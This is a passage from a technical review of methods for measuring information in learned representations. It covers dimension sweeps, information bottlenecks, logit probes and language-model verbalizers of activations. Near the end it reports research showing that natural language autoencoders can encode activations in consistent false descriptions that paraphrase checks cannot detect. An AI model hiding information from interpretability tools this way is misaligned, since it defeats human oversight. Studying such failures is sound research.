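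To count the dimensions in use, they compute the covariance between every number in $Z_X$ and every number in $Z_Y$. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, give the strengths of the separate links between the two compressed views. The participation ratio turns them into an effective dimension:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \cdots)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}$$

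Four equal singular values give exactly 4. Values of 3 and 1 give $16/10 = 1.6$, because the weaker link counts for less than a full dimension. For the same values, squaring them first, as in the ratio that Wu and Pillow suggest, gives 1.2, and a version based on entropy gives about 1.8. Gulati and colleagues chose their formula as a middle ground and say there is no prior reason to prefer it.

With the hybrid readout, the oversized model recovered the true number of Gaussian variables as long as each carried enough information. It also gave a dimension of about 1 for the eight clusters, where an oversized dot-product model gave about 7. Using one large model thus saves computation but doesn't compensate for a readout that is too simple.

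The Gaussian tests suit the participation ratio because all their hidden variables are equally informative, which may not be true of real signals. The reliable variance that Gauthaman and colleagues found in human visual cortex fell roughly as $k^{-1.6}$. Applying the formula directly to 10,000 values that follow this law gives a participation ratio of about 4.5, although none of the values is zero. Many small values can also make the ratio too high. Four singular values of 1 and sixty of 0.01 give 5.3, even if the sixty are pure noise. The ratio is most reliable when the singular values have a clear gap, as they did in these tests, so all the singular values are worth reporting too.

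Other kinds of oversized model may use their spare dimensions. Zeng, Pérez De Jesús and colleagues (2023), in *Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data*, placed five-dimensional random data in a 20-dimensional space and trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. An ordinary autoencoder spread the data over all its available dimensions. Adding several linear layers in the middle and a penalty on large weights shrank the unneeded dimensions to almost exactly zero, leaving five. A count such as Mayo and colleagues' 95%-variance measure therefore depends partly on whether training discourages a model from using spare dimensions.

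### Noise, batch size and sample size

Adding independent noise to all 500 observed numbers lowered the mutual information, but the saturation size stayed the same over the range that Gulati and colleagues tested. Two standard methods that infer dimension from the distances between neighbouring data points were right without noise, but with noise their estimates rose towards the 500 observed dimensions.

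The comparison favours the method with two views, because noise that is independent in each view adds nothing to the information they share. A method that uses one view at a time can't separate noise from signal. Some noise is even necessary when both views come from the same hidden variables, because if each view determined continuous hidden variables perfectly, the mutual information would be infinite and its curve would have no plateau.

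The estimate became inaccurate when the batch was too small to sample all the hidden directions. A fixed dataset adds the risk of overfitting, because the network can memorise which views go together, and the training estimate then keeps rising. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore report the training estimate from the point in training when the estimate on held-out data peaks. With this rule and one oversized model, Gulati and colleagues got the right dimension in both main tests from about 1,000 samples.

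More hidden variables require more data. Abdelaleem and colleagues fixed the shared information at 4 bits and the number of observed dimensions at 500, and estimated the information with a dot-product readout.

| Hidden variables | Information per variable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 bits | correct with fewer than 500 samples |
| 100 | 0.04 bits | only partly recovered with about 100,000 samples |
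| 500 | 0.008 bits | far too low with about 100,000 samples |

The method can therefore work with far fewer samples than you would expect for a 500-dimensional problem, but only if the hidden structure is simple. The estimate of about ten dimensions in V1 comes from the same family of methods, so it has the same limit.

Sweeps can find higher dimensions in clean data. *A model for the dimension of the inertial manifold* (2026) describes an autoencoder sweep on simulations of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves. In one case the error levelled off at 60 dimensions, while a theoretical model predicted about 57. But Zeng and colleagues note that the drop in error at the true dimension is less sharp for more complex systems.

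### Pendulums and spins

Videos of pendulums are more realistic data whose true dimension is also known. A single pendulum's state has two dimensions, its angle and angular velocity, and a double pendulum's has four. Gulati and colleagues used videos of a simulated single pendulum and a real double pendulum from *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues. One frame doesn't show velocity, so each $X$ was two consecutive frames and each $Y$ was the next two. An oversized model with the hybrid readout gave estimates of about 2 dimensions for the single pendulum and about 4 for the double pendulum.

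Earlier methods were less accurate on the more complicated systems. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports that the NSV baseline gave 2.15 for a single pendulum, 3.52 for a double pendulum and 4.46 for an elastic double pendulum, whose true dimension is 6. The paper's own method gave 2.17, 4.02 and 6.00, so mutual information isn't the only way to estimate dimension accurately.

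The estimated dimension still depended somewhat on when training stopped. The single-pendulum information estimate neared the 8-bit limit for its batch size, so the usual stopping rule could stop training very late. Gulati and colleagues instead stopped when the held-out information estimate reached a set fraction of its maximum. Most fractions gave a dimension of about 2 for the single pendulum, but stopping very late pushed it towards 3. For the double pendulum, stopping near the maximum gave a dimension of about 4. Someone who didn't know the true dimensions might find it hard to choose one rule for both systems.

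These videos also show that the number of dimensions is a poor guide to the number of bits. The pendulum's two dimensions carried nearly 8 bits, even with the estimator's limit, while the four Gaussian variables carried 2 bits.

The last test used the Ising model, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Gulati and colleagues split each grid into two halves and measured what the halves shared. At low temperatures nearly all spins point the same way, so the halves share one variable, the overall direction, which carries about 1 bit. Near the critical temperature, where this order breaks down, the grid contains aligned patches of many sizes and the effective dimension rises.

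No exact count is available there, but theory predicts how the number of independent patches along the boundary depends on temperature and grid size. When Gulati and colleagues rescaled temperature accordingly, the curves for different grid sizes coincided. This supports how the estimate varies with temperature and grid size, but it can't confirm the estimate's absolute value.

### Static noise as a shortcut

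The pendulum result depends on the past and future sharing only the pendulum's state. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, tested this by adding random speckle to the videos. When the speckle changed in every frame, the model could still recover the pendulum's angle about as well as a network trained directly on the angle. When each video had its own fixed speckle, so that the past and future shared it too, the error rose towards chance as the speckle got stronger.

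Fixed speckle gave the encoder a shortcut in the matching task. The mismatched pairs came from different videos, so the encoder could find the true partner by recognising the speckle and had little need to track the pendulum. Taking mismatched pairs from other moments in the same video, where the speckle is identical, removed this shortcut. The encoder then captured the pendulum's angle again, but this method requires each video to cover a good range of the pendulum's states.

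Mutual information is therefore as vulnerable to shortcuts as the other scores. A sweep counts the dimensions that help match the two views, and the choice of mismatched pairs determines which dimensions help.

### Failures at small bottleneck sizes

*Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) reports a full sweep on the simulated pendulum. The readout predicts the future point in the compressed space and scores each candidate by its squared distance from the prediction, so it already contains the squared terms that a dot product lacks. Mutual information stopped rising at two dimensions. Probes recovered both angle and angular velocity from two dimensions, but could not recover either accurately from one.

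These results come from the best of ten training runs at each size, selected by mutual information on held-out videos. The runs at size 2 varied greatly. The table shows a probe's error in recovering the angle.

| Bottleneck size | Best run | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28° | 13.49° | 16.14° |
| 8 | 0.20° | 0.23° | 0.03° |

The best runs with two and eight dimensions are almost equally good, so two dimensions are enough to represent the angle. But training often failed to find a good solution with two dimensions, while it succeeded every time with eight. A sweep would therefore put the saturation size at 2 if it used the best run, but higher if it used the average error.

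The eight-dimensional models didn't use the extra dimensions for additional variables. Methods based on neighbouring points gave an intrinsic dimension of about 2. The participation ratio was slightly higher, which Martini and colleagues attribute to the curvature of the surface the compressed states lie on. The first two principal components held about 90% of the variance, but plotting them didn't show the expected ring of pendulum states.

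A low score at a small bottleneck size can therefore mean that the information doesn't fit, or that training failed to fit it. The distinction matters most for sweeps with nonlinear networks, such as Hernandez and Andreas's probes. Running each size several times and choosing the best run on separate validation data would help tell the two apart. Another check is to train a wide bottleneck first, then train a second network to compress its output to the narrow size. If the score stays high, the original failure came from training.

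Reduced-rank regression directly computes the linear map of a given rank with the lowest squared error on the training data. Comparing Mayo and colleagues' image bottlenecks with that solution at each size would show how much of any loss came from the training procedure.

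## Bottlenecks measured in bits

A bottleneck sweep limits dimensions but not bits, and fifty 32-bit numbers can hold 1,600 bits. An experimenter can limit bits by adding noise to the bottleneck and varying the amount of noise instead of the number of dimensions.

### How noise limits a channel

Suppose a signal with variance $P$ passes through one dimension that adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $N$. The information that gets through is the uncertainty about the output minus the uncertainty that remains once the signal is known. For a given variance, no distribution is more uncertain than a Gaussian, so at most

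$$\tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e(P+N)\big) - \tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e N\big) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right)$$

bits get through. This maximum is the channel's capacity, and $P/N$ is its signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 1, each dimension carries at most half a bit and fifty dimensions carry 25. At a ratio of 15, each carries at most 2 bits and fifty carry 100. Getting 32 bits through a single dimension would take a ratio of about $2^{64}$.

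Capacity doesn't depend on the number of dimensions alone. Five dimensions with a ratio of 1,023 also carry 25 bits.

An experimenter who adds noise also has to limit the signal's size or penalise the information it carries, because training can otherwise make the signal larger. Multiplying the signal by a thousand raises the signal-to-noise power ratio a millionfold and adds as much as 10 bits per dimension.

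### The variational information bottleneck

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and colleagues turned the information bottleneck objective into a penalty that works with ordinary neural networks. They maximise $I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$. Unlike in Tishby and colleagues' formula, $\beta$ multiplies the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ means a narrower bottleneck.

Neither term can be computed directly for inputs such as photographs. For a noisy encoder that turns each input $x$ into a distribution $p(z|x)$, the penalty term is

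$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. The difficulty is $p(z)$, the distribution of the bottleneck's output over all possible inputs. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution $r(z)$, a standard Gaussian in their main experiments. This gives

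$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) = I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big) \ \ge\ I(X;Z)$$

The left side is easy to compute and never underestimates the information. If the encoder gives a dimension the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for some input, that dimension costs

$$\frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2}{2\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

Large means and small variances both increase the penalty, so training can't avoid it by making the signal larger. If the means are centred on zero and vary across inputs with variance $1-\sigma^2$, the average penalty in bits is $\tfrac12\log_2(1/\sigma^2)$, which matches the capacity formula. When $\sigma^2 = 1/16$, the signal-to-noise ratio is 15 and the average penalty is 2 bits.

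For the reward term, a second network $q(y|z)$ predicts the target from the bottleneck. Its accuracy gives a lower bound:

$$I(Z;Y) \ \ge\ H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\,\log_2 q(y|z)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the target, meaning the number of bits needed on average to specify it. It is fixed by the data, so training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y|z)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

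The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each dimension. Training draws $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ with fresh noise $\varepsilon$ each time. A sweep repeats training at many values of $\beta$ and plots the score against the measured bits.

Alemi and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a bottleneck of 256 dimensions. The error rate rose sharply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01, where the bottleneck carried less than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits and could no longer distinguish all ten digits. The lowest error was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came when the bound on the information was between about 10 and 100 bits, or less than half a bit per dimension.

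The bound can be much too high. If an encoder gave every input the same distribution, with mean 3 and variance 1, it would pass no information, but the bound would be 6.5 bits. Training tends to remove an excess this obvious, but some usually remains.

An upper bound is still enough to show that a decoder needs little information. If a decoder like Brain-Diffuser were swept this way and kept most of its score at a measured 6 bits, the bottleneck would contain at most 6 bits about the picture, barely more than the 5.3 bits needed to name one of 40 equally likely categories. A sweep over dimensions can't establish such a limit. If the score needed 60 measured bits, the decoder might be using rich detail or the encoder might be inefficient.

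### Compressing word vectors for parsing

*Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck* (Li and Eisner, 2019) applied the method to ELMo's word representations in nine languages. A noisy encoder compressed each word separately, and a parser used the compressed sentence to predict which word each word depends on and the type of dependency. Li and Eisner trained the encoder and parser together, with penalties from $10^{-6}$ to 10 and bottlenecks of 5 to 512 dimensions.

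A five-dimensional bottleneck worked about as well as a 256-dimensional one when both carried the same number of bits. The wider bottleneck had more noise in each dimension. This is direct evidence that the number of dimensions can be a poor measure of what a decoder needs.

Li and Eisner report information in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. In one setting, they estimated that each compressed word carried about 72 bits of information, only about 5 of which depended on the rest of the sentence. Both figures come from upper bounds. The small contribution from context fits Hernandez and Andreas's finding that a few dimensions mostly capture what kind of word something is.

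They also compared several inputs to the parser. The table gives the percentage of words with the correct head and relation.

| Input to the parser | English | Average of nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation, 1,024 dimensions | 82.4% | 80.1% |
| Principal components, 256 dimensions | 82.3% | 79.1% |
| Trained encoder without noise, 256 dimensions | 83.9% | 81.6% |
| Trained encoder with noise, 256 dimensions | 85.1% | 82.6% |
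| One of 64 tags | 74.2% | 70.3% |

The two trained encoders with 256 dimensions differ only in the noise, so on average, training a narrower input added 1.5 points and limiting its information added another 1.0. Li and Eisner say that the noisy encoder did best in eight languages, but in Spanish it wasn't significantly better than the noiseless encoder, and in Italian it wasn't significantly better than the noiseless encoder or the full representation.

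The last row limits bits the other way, with a fixed list of codewords. A tag chosen from 64 can carry at most 6 bits, whatever the encoder does, so this limit doesn't depend on an estimate. The tags did slightly better than hand-assigned parts of speech, which averaged 69.2%. Li and Eisner didn't test a parser given no information about the words, so it's hard to say what share of the useful information 6 bits preserve.

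With light compression, a classifier could recover a word's stem, such as "play" from "player", with an error rate below 15%. With stronger compression, at $\beta = 0.01$, the error rose to 66% for ELMo's first layer and 89% for its second. Parts of speech were easier to predict at this setting than with more or less compression. The compression therefore removed much of a word's identity but kept its grammatical role.

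### Bits per pixel in image classification

Those encoders were trained along with a new parser, so the results don't show what an existing system uses. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, added noise inside image classifiers that had already been trained and kept their weights fixed. If $R$ is the activity at one layer, the next layer receives

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

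where the noise $\varepsilon$ has the same mean and variance as $R$. Each number in the layer has its own $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ it passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ noise replaces it completely. Schulz and colleagues choose this mask to keep the classification accurate while minimising the information that passes. Adding up the information at each location gives a heatmap in bits. In one picture of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree almost none.

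The mask was chosen in two ways, by fitting it separately to each image and by training a second network to predict it. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a 1,000-class classifier that was 76.0% accurate without a bottleneck. Information is averaged over the $k$ numbers in the layer.

| $\beta$ | Fitted mask: information | Fitted mask: accuracy | Predicted mask: information | Predicted mask: accuracy |
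|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1/k$ | 0.525 | 96.3% | 0.628 | 75.6% |
| $1/k$ | 0.248 | 100% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
| $10/k$ | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
| $100/k$ | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

A bottleneck can't add information about the image, so the rise from 76% to 100% must come from the fitted mask. The mask is fitted using the correct answer, so it can hide whatever made the classifier choose a different one. These accuracies therefore don't show how much information the classifier needs. The predicted mask is a fairer test, because predicting a mask for a new image doesn't use the correct answer.

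The totals are also hard to interpret. These layers have hundreds of thousands of numbers, so even 0.079 bits per number adds up to tens of thousands of bits. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes fewer than 10. Some of the gap is real, since an early layer describes the image before the network has reduced it to a label. But Schulz and colleagues treat every number as independent, so if a hundred neighbouring numbers carry the same signal, the total counts it a hundred times.

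The formula overstates the information even for a single number. If its activity is Gaussian and $\lambda = 0.5$, signal and noise are equally strong and the true information is 0.5 bits. The formula gives 0.64 bits because the mixture has only half the variance assumed in the formula.

The heatmaps are more useful for comparing regions. On ResNet-50, 62% of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the box around the labelled object, compared with 47% for the best earlier method and 17% for random scores. The box size determined how many pixels were counted for each image.

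Schulz and colleagues guarantee that a region with zero bits isn't necessary for the classification, but they acknowledge that the original network might still use it when there is no noise. For example, in a picture with two dogs, the mask could discard either one.

### One channel per feature

A single bottleneck gives a total but doesn't show which inputs the information came from. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, give every input feature its own noisy encoder. A network then combines the compressed features to predict the target. This distributed information bottleneck minimises

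$$\beta\sum_i I(U_i;X_i) - I(U_1,\dots,U_n;Y)$$

where $U_i$ is the compressed version of feature $X_i$. Training starts with almost no penalty and raises $\beta$ until nothing gets through, so one run covers the whole sweep.

In one example, a model predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 12 features describing the date, time and weather. With a total of 2 bits, the model mainly distinguished commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day. With 4 bits, it also separated morning from evening commuting and used whether it was a working day, and it did about as well as models that add up a separate effect for each feature.

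Murphy and Bassett warn that these results are easy to overinterpret. One bit needn't be the answer to a yes-or-no question, because a noisy encoder can make many values partly distinguishable. The method also shows which differences reach the predictor but not how they affect the prediction.

*Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (Murphy and Bassett, 2023) tested the method on a logic circuit with ten binary inputs and one output. The inputs have 1,024 possible subsets, few enough to calculate exactly how much information each carries about the output. A single training run found most of the best subsets, starting with the input that passes through the fewest gates.

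They then applied it to simulated glass under strain, predicting whether a sudden rearrangement of particles was about to start at a given place. The inputs were 100 measurements of how densely particles were packed at different distances.

| Total information | Slowly cooled glass | Rapidly cooled glass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 71.8% accuracy | 69.5% accuracy |
| 20 bits | 91.3% accuracy | 85.4% accuracy |

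For the slowly cooled glass, the most useful single bit came mainly from two measurements near the centre. Each encoder learned a threshold that separated low densities from high ones. Twenty bits gave about the same accuracy as a standard linear classifier with all 100 measurements at full precision.

These totals are more reliable than those from one large bottleneck. Each channel carries so little information that Murphy and Bassett could estimate upper and lower bounds on the amount that differ by only about 0.01 bits.

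The method works poorly on redundant, noisy inputs such as brain scans. In the earlier example, 14,000 voxels each record the same weak signal plus their own noise. If each voxel's channel adds noise with variance 10, it passes about 0.07 bits. This adds up to 970 bits over all the voxels, yet their average contains only 1.9 bits about the signal. A single bottleneck applied after averaging the voxels could deliver the same 1.9 bits with a total of about 2. Most of the 970 bits describe noise, so the total depends heavily on whether the experimenter compresses before or after combining the inputs.

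### The size of the label

When the output is a label, a single bottleneck can instead give a total that is far too small. The information about a label can't exceed the label's entropy, which is at most $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$ bits for 1,000 classes. A bottleneck placed after the classifier's computation could pass only the label, however much of the image the classifier needed to work it out.

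Suppose a task has 1,000 random binary inputs, and the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The answer takes 1 bit, but changing any input reverses it. A single bottleneck with a strong enough encoder would need to pass only that 1 bit, while a distributed bottleneck would need to pass all 1,000.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that this also breaks the usual sweep over $\beta$. If every input has exactly one correct label, the data-processing inequality gives

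$$I(Z;Y) - \beta I(X;Z) \ \le\ (1-\beta)\,I(Z;Y) \ \le\ (1-\beta)\,H(Y)$$

A bottleneck that copies the label reaches this limit for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so the sweep should keep returning the same solution instead of a gradual trade-off.

On MNIST, Kolchinsky and colleagues found only three solutions: one with no compression, at about 11.5 bits, one that kept roughly the 3.3 bits of the label, and one that kept nothing. So in theory, the task required fewer bits than the 10 to 100 that Alemi and colleagues measured at their best settings. The excess probably comes partly from the loose bound and partly from imperfect training.

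The remedy that Kolchinsky and colleagues propose is to square the penalty:

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)^2$$

Each bit that passes through the bottleneck can add one bit of information about the label, up to the label's entropy. An ordinary linear penalty rises by the same amount for each bit, so it's best to pass either all of these bits or none. A squared penalty rises more with each further bit, so the best amount becomes $1/(2\beta)$, up to the label's entropy. On MNIST, the squared penalty produced solutions that passed some of the bits but not all.

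Those solutions weren't very informative, however. In one, the bottleneck put 1 and 7 in their own groups and merged the other eight digits into a third. Other runs with the same penalty grouped the digits differently. Kolchinsky and colleagues also prove that a bottleneck can be optimal at any point on the curve by passing on the label some of the time and nothing otherwise, so a summary can be optimal in this sense without being a useful description of the input.

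The problem is smaller for decoders that produce images or long texts, because these outputs have far more entropy than a label.

### Encoders that compute the answer

A trained encoder can also hide the answer in something the experimenter doesn't count. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train one network to select the important parts of an input and another to predict the label from only those parts. One such method was 96.0% accurate when allowed a single pixel of each MNIST digit.

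A single pixel of a handwritten digit reveals little about which digit it is, but a selector that sees the whole image can classify the digit and choose a different pixel position for each answer. The choice among 784 positions can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector never has to select more than one feature.

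The same training can leave out features that matter. In their medical example, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's death. The selector could use the blood test to choose which of the two to show. The predictor would learn to infer the blood test result from that choice, so the explanation would not include the blood test.

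Training a new predictor on the selected pixels doesn't expose the problem, since the new predictor can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluator on inputs with random features hidden. Because the hidden positions are then unrelated to the label, the evaluator has to rely on the visible values. They use this evaluator to test other methods, and they train a selector against a predictor built the same way.

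The other designs are partly protected. In the distributed bottleneck, each encoder receives only one feature, so it can't compute an answer that depends on several. The classifiers that Schulz and colleagues analysed were frozen, so they couldn't learn a new code. But the network that predicts the mask receives activity from later layers, including the last one, so the classifier's prediction can affect what an earlier layer passes on, and the heatmap doesn't count this information.

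For a bottleneck sweep, using a linear encoder with added noise would limit both the encoder's computation and its capacity. If all the variables are Gaussian, the best possible encoder has this form, so the restriction doesn't make the results worse.

### Networks without noise

Researchers have also tried to measure $I(X;Z)$ in ordinary networks without added noise. Amjad and Geiger proved that this quantity is usually infinite when the inputs are continuous. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that several well-known studies got finite, changing values because they first rounded each neuron's activity into bins.

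The result then depends on the bin width. In the earlier example of 1,024 equally likely scans, narrow bins would give the full 10 bits, but wider bins might put the scans into 32 equal groups and give 5 bits for the same network. A falling estimate during training can show that activity is becoming more clustered, but the noiseless network hasn't lost any information.

Kolchinsky and colleagues recommend using noisy or rounded activity in such cases. If the network itself runs with this noise or rounding, the rest of the network receives only the information that remains, so the measurement describes a real limit. If the experimenter adds noise only to take the measurement, the number of bits depends on how much noise they chose.

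Recent work still uses the noisy version. *InfoCons* (2025), for example, applies the variational bottleneck to find which parts of a point cloud matter most to a classifier. A point cloud is a set of positions in space that describes a three-dimensional shape.

### Information the task doesn't need

Without a penalty on information, a narrow channel can carry much more than its task requires. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models to say in one word whether a particular object was in a picture. The answer is a single bit. To produce it, a model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, called a logit. The researchers trained linear probes to predict other facts about the picture from small sets of the highest logits.

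The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, corrected for how common each answer is. The wider set has twice as many logits as the model has layers, which is between 66 and 82. In the fourth column, the probe gets only the top 20 logits for each question, which is what many commercial services allow. Each missing logit is set to the lowest visible value.

| Property | Chance | Top 2 logits | Wider set | Only 20 visible | Best internal layer |
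|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object asked about | 12% | 14% | 85% | 48% | 85% |
| Size of the object asked about | 50% | 56% | 81% | 67% | 89% |
| Whether there is a person, when not asked | 50% | 50% | 73% | 58% | 94% |

The question often named the colour, which partly explains the colour result. But probes could also recover an object's colour, material and size when the question hadn't mentioned them, though less accurately. The person result comes from ordinary photographs and questions about other things.

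A linear probe recovered very little information from the top two logits, for "yes" and "no". It recovered far more from the wider set of logits, even though the model needed only those two to answer.

The top logits are also a privacy risk, because users can often see them or estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. In tests on two properties, probes that saw only 20 logits did better than chance after training on as few as 100 questions.

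## Language models that describe another model's activations

Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes on logits, and each probe recovered a property that the researchers had chosen in advance. An activation verbalizer is more open-ended because it uses one language model to describe another model's activations in words. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or word fragment). A verbalizer is a decoder that outputs text, and like the brain decoders built on language models, it has a strong generative prior.

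The model under study is the target, and the model that describes its activations is the verbalizer. The verbalizer is often a copy of the target, in which case Patchscopes and SelfIE need no training. Both methods run the target on some text, take the last token's activation and insert it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", which the verbalizer completes. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) instead gives the verbalizer the activations of every token and fine-tunes it to answer questions about them.

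### Answering without the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether these descriptions reveal anything that a researcher couldn't learn by prompting the target. They used a common benchmark in which the input names something, such as the United States, and the verbalizer must supply a related fact, such as its currency. For comparison, they gave the input text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model, with no activations inserted. The table averages accuracy over six kinds of fact.

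| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, activations of all tokens | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, one activation | 38% | 27% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

Patchscopes did worst, even though the scoring favored it. It inserts the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn, and it is scored as correct if any of the resulting outputs contains the right answer. With Llama, its average fell to about 10% when it was limited to one source layer and one output.

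The text-only model has the same weights as the target, so it computes the same activations when it reads the input. Its score therefore shows that asking the target works as well as inspecting its activations. It does not show that the activations contain nothing beyond the text.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary Llama that received only the reconstructed text averaged 64% on the benchmark, the same as LIT. A verbalizer could therefore match LIT's score by recovering the input and answering from facts learned in its own training, though LIT may not work this way internally.

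### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of made-up people, which the verbalizer never saw. Each person had six attributes, including a country and a favourite food. They made three versions of the data: one with attributes typical for someone with that name, one with those attributes shuffled among the people, and one with invented names and attributes.

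| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Attributes shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Names and attributes invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's accuracy fell sharply when the answer could no longer be guessed from the name. On activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so they seem to have recognised the name and guessed.

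One can write this guess as a sum over the names that the activation might represent:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{activation}) = \sum_{\text{name}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{name})\; P(\text{name} \mid \text{activation})$$

The activation determines only the right-hand factor, while the left-hand factor is the verbalizer's own knowledge, which serves as the generative prior. When both models contain the same knowledge, a guess from this prior is also correct about the target, so an ordinary benchmark can't distinguish it from a reading of the activation.

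The zeros on invented facts could also be because the activations didn't contain the attributes in a readable form. The target had learned the facts, but a model may not retrieve someone's favourite food every time it reads their name. In a larger set of invented biographies with at most ten options per attribute, linear probes on the target's activations averaged 25% accuracy. Guessing among ten equally common options would give 10%, so the probes found some information but not much.

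In a more convincing reverse test, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the invented facts and gave it activations from a target model that had not been trained on them.

| Who knows the invented facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target and verbalizer | 35% | 24% |
| Verbalizer only | 37% | 27% |

The bottom row is a baseline in which the target did not know the facts. Both methods scored slightly higher there than when the target knew them, so neither shows any gain from the target's knowledge.

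All these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and verbalizers that answer specific questions. A verbalizer can use the question to guess the answer, which is one reason to design verbalizers that receive no question.

### Text as the bottleneck

A natural language autoencoder checks a description of an activation by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built such systems for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs. A second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and outputs an estimate $\hat h$ of $h$. The English description takes the place of the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without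 Explaining*, 2026).

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune both on summaries that Claude wrote after reading the text that produced each activation, because training was unstable without this step. They then train the two together, using regression for the reconstructor and reinforcement learning for the verbalizer, which gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

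They measure what survives the text as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

This is a floor-adjusted score, with the average activation $\bar h$ as the floor and perfect reconstruction in place of the full-input score. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. A verbalizer that had learned only to imitate summaries of the input therefore achieved roughly half of the final score.

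A description that copied the whole input would do even better, because the reconstructor begins as a copy of the target's early layers and could in principle recompute the activation exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent full copying by limiting descriptions to under 500 tokens and using longer inputs, though some descriptions still quote whole sentences.

The measure also weights information by variance, so a fact that hardly changes the activation adds little to the score, even if it strongly affects what the model does next.

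### Whether the words mean what they say

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. If the verbalizer wrote about dogs whenever the input was a baking recipe, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" means baking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by starting a 7-billion-parameter model's training from deliberately implausible descriptions. The autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even with a normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

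Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the information isn't in the exact wording. But these tests can't detect a consistent false code. If the descriptions always used "dogs" to mean baking, the reconstructor would still map the French translation to baking.

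In other, more direct checks, they found that descriptions often got specific details wrong, such as naming a historical source that the input never mentioned, but were more reliable about the input's general theme. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

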